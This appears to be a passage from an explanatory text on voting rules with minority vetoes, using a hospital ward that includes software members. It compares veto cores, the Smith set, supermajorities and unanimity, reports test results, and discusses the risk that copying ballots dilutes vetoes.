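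Members judge a set of remaining options by the worst one in it, and they refuse to help exclude any option they approve. An option fails if, whenever it remains, some coalition could reallocate its budgets to guarantee each of its members a better worst case. While C remains, P2 and P3 can pool almost 0.4 of budget to exclude it, which leaves them with nothing worse than A, and no members will use their budget to exclude A.

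This protects minorities but doesn't require anyone to approve the chosen option. Suppose five members have six options. Each of the first five options is the last choice of a different member, and the other four members approve it. Everyone ranks the sixth option second to last and disapproves of it. Each member can exclude its last choice, because it prefers 5/6 of the options to that choice and the rule requires more than 4/5. That leaves only the sixth option, which nobody approves.

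Larger budgets would help ensure that accepted options have broad support. Multiplying every budget by ω > 1 means that at least a fraction 1 − 1/ω of the members must approve an option for it to be accepted. Doubling the budgets therefore guarantees that at least half of the members approve every accepted option, but it also doubles the veto power of every small group.

Dong and colleagues prefer the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which measures a coalition against the number of members who approve the option. A coalition S whose members all disapprove c blocks it if

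|S| / s_c > 1 − μ(B_S(c)).

An option that nobody approves fails automatically. If more than half of the members disapprove c, the left side is greater than 1, so they can block it however they rank it. When everyone outside a coalition of s members approves an option, the left side is s/(n − s), and this is the coalition's veto power up to half of the group. With 100 members, the rules compare as follows:

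| Size of coalition | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted version | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |

The approval-weighted version also prevents a reversal in which adding a member who disapproves of an option makes that option acceptable. Suppose a sixth member joins the ward, ranks the options A, C, B and approves only A. Under the disapproval veto core, P2 and P3 are now a third of the group. They prefer exactly 2/3 of the options to C but need more than 2/3, so they lose their veto. The new member can't restore it by joining them, because A is the only option all three prefer to C. Under the approval-weighted version, C still has three approvals, and P2 and P3 can still block it.

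The drawback is that the result can be empty. In the six-option example, the approval-weighted version excludes every option. A rule that gives members their proportional veto there must return either an option that nobody wants or no option.

### Clearly better options

The disapproval Smith set deals with options that are acceptable but clearly worse than others. A member counts in favour of x over y if they approve x but not y, or if they disapprove both but prefer x. Option x is at least as good as y if at least as many members count in favour of x over y as of y over x. The set contains every option that can be linked to each of the others by a chain of such comparisons, a definition that also works when the comparisons form cycles.

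On the ward, A beats B by three to nothing and C by two to nothing, so A is the only option in the set. P2 and P3 prefer B to A, but their preference doesn't count because they approve both. Whenever some options have everyone's approval, the set contains exactly those options.

By itself, this rule gives no veto to a coalition smaller than half the group. It can also select an option that nobody approves if all the alternatives are equally unpopular. Applying the Approval-Weighted Veto Core first, then the disapproval Smith set to the remaining options, avoids both problems and covers all three reasons for exclusion.

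### How often the rules failed

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five collections of votes. CoVal contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any of them as unacceptable. The kidney data consist of 60 simulated votes on 100 imaginary patients, based on the priorities of 301 people. The Moral Machine data consist of 60 votes on 100 policies for self-driving cars, with models of 137 countries as the voters. The other two collections are nine votes from political surveys and 600 artificial elections.

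This table gives the number of votes in which a rule accepted at least one option it should have excluded, and leaves out principles that a rule never broke:

| Rule | Failure | CoVal | Artificial | Political | Kidney | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | A minority could have blocked the option | 50 | 115 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Majority threshold | A unanimously approved option existed | 150 | – | – | – | 60 |
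| Disapproval veto core | Less than half approved | 52 | 347 | 9 | 60 | 60 |
| Disapproval veto core | A unanimously approved option existed | 154 | – | – | – | 60 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | A unanimously approved option existed | 132 | – | – | – | 60 |
| Disapproval Smith set | Less than half approved | 7 | 106 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disapproval Smith set | A minority could have blocked the option | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

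All 60 Moral Machine votes, but only 175 of the CoVal votes, had an option that everyone approved. A rule could fail by passing over such an option only in those votes. "A minority could have blocked the option" means the option was outside the disapproval veto core.

The theorems had already guaranteed that the combined rule would never fail, so the results are more useful for showing how often the other rules did. On the political data, typically only 4% of voters approved of the least popular option that the disapproval veto core accepted. The combined rule is much stricter, and on the kidney data it often left only about one patient, so there was little left to choose.

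These counts are a rough guide to real groups. The imaginary patients and the car policies were random, and many voters in the political surveys ranked only their favourites, which leaves out the information about least-liked options that vetoes depend on. Dong and colleagues also assume honest ballots and leave open how often members could gain by marking acceptable options as unacceptable.

### Members have vetoes and patients don't

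The vetoes on the ward partly worked, because P2 and P3 excluded C despite being outnumbered, and every member avoided its worst option. But the patient who bears the risk of A had no vote, and A passed under every rule in this section.

Vetoes help members who object on the patient's behalf. Under the disapproval veto core, any two of the five members can exclude A if both rank it last and disapprove it, whereas under plurality the objections from P2 and P3 made no difference. But someone still has to notice the missing six hours and object.

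The hospital could appoint a patient representative, who would rank the options B, C, A and disapprove of A. A would still pass, because one member of six can block an option only by preferring more than 5/6 of the options to it, and the representative prefers only 2/3 of them to A. The extra ballot would also let C pass again, because P2 and P3 would no longer be a large enough share of the group to block it. It would take three such representatives to exclude A.

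An absolute veto would be enough, but the patient whom B would move and the patient whose operation C would postpone could ask for one too, and three absolute vetoes might rule out every option. A fixed safety limit is narrower because it excludes A on Monday but leaves it available on Tuesday.

The ward must apply such a limit before the vetoes. If the vetoes come first, only A passes, and the limit then removes A, leaving no plan. If the limit removes A first, P2 and P3 prefer only half of the remaining options to C. That isn't enough to exclude C under the disapproval veto core, so C passes and B fails. The approval-weighted version gives P2 and P3 more power. They can exclude C because it has three approvals and 2/3 is greater than 1/2. The other three exclude B, so the ward has no plan.

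### Copies and coalitions

A veto that depends on a coalition's share of the group is also open to copying. This table adds software members one at a time to the three people. All of them vote like P1, and the rule is the disapproval veto core with all three options on the list:

| Members | Can A's supporters exclude B? | Can P2 and P3 exclude C? | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 and P3 | No | Yes | A and B |
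| With S1 | Yes | Yes | A |
| With S1 and S2 | Yes | Yes | A |
| With S1, S2 and another copy | Yes | No | A and C |

P1 alone cannot exclude B, but P1 and one software member together can. If two more copies of that member join, P2 and P3 lose their veto over C. Whoever runs the copies can thus remove an option that P2 and P3 like and bring back one that they reject.

Ianovski and Kondratev give an example of how much one ballot can matter. With four members and five options, each member can veto one option, leaving only one. When a fifth member joins, nobody can veto anything alone, and four options remain. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core slows dilution, because removing P2 and P3's veto takes three copies beyond S1 and S2. Attaching every vote to a person, as ordinary voting does, is a better remedy.

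### Unanimity and supermajorities

Unanimity gives every member a veto over every change. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended it in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that a person expects to lose least from other people's collective decisions when every decision needs everyone's agreement. A rational person would therefore always support unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. But the argument concerns people who have a vote, and all five members of the ward approve the early discharge.

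Rae (1975) held that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. On the ward, keeping everyone in place is also a decision, so if P1 objects to it and P2 objects to every alternative, one of them will get an outcome they did not accept.

Groups often require a supermajority, such as four votes out of five to replace the current plan. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) says supermajorities are meant to protect the status quo from accidental majorities and to prevent it from changing in a circle. When the hospital corrected only the two software ballots, the majorities formed a circle in which only B's win over A had four votes. If a change needs four votes, B can replace A and no other change is possible, which breaks the circle. But the result now depends on the current plan. The ward ends with B if it starts with A or B, and with C if it starts with C.

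A supermajority also gives some protection against copies. *Safe Voting* (2020) gets the same effect by adding votes for the status quo in proportion to the number of voters and then using simple majority. If the ward added two such votes to its five ballots, P1, S1 and S2 would lose four to three when voting to replace the current plan, even though they outnumber P2 and P3.

A supermajority rule protects the patient only if the current plan is safe. If the ward already keeps patients for 24 hours and moves someone else when it needs a bed, the three members who prefer A to B cannot change that. But if the ward discharges patients after 18 hours, a majority of three cannot end that practice either. People harmed by the status quo need more allies to change it under a supermajority rule than under simple majority. For decades, opponents of civil rights bills in the US Senate blocked or delayed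 them with the filibuster, which lets a minority hold up a bill.

### When doing nothing is harmful

A high threshold is cautious only if doing nothing is fairly safe. Suppose each member independently approves a good plan 95% of the time. Five members will all approve it 77% of the time, but twenty only 36% of the time. If an ambulance is on its way and the ward has no free bed, most of those refusals could do serious harm. A member who can block everything may also demand a favour in return for agreeing.

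Unanimity can waste information too. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose letting each member consent, dissent or veto. A reform passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes it. In their example, three members consider a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each receives a private signal that is right two thirds of the time. Under unanimity, a member with an unfavorable signal can only consent or block the reform. The member's vote matters only if the other two consent, which suggests that their signals were favorable, so the member sometimes consents too. The group then chooses correctly about 65% of the time.

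If members can dissent without vetoing, they can report their signals honestly and follow the majority, which is right 74% of the time. Separating dissent from veto therefore improves decisions among members who want the same thing, but a member with a private reason to keep the status quo can still veto and cause a deadlock.

The ward can sometimes avoid a deadlock by listing inaction as an option. With A excluded, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core rejected both B and C. Suppose the ward adds "leave everyone in place", which all five members rank last and disapprove of. P2 and P3 now prefer only one of the three options to C. To block C, they need more than 2/3 on the left side of the blocking condition, but they have exactly 2/3, so C passes and the ward postpones the operation.

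The same arithmetic creates a loophole, because P1 could also save C by adding any absurd plan that everyone ranks last. Inaction belongs on the list because it will happen if nothing else passes, but before the vote the ward should decide who may add other options.
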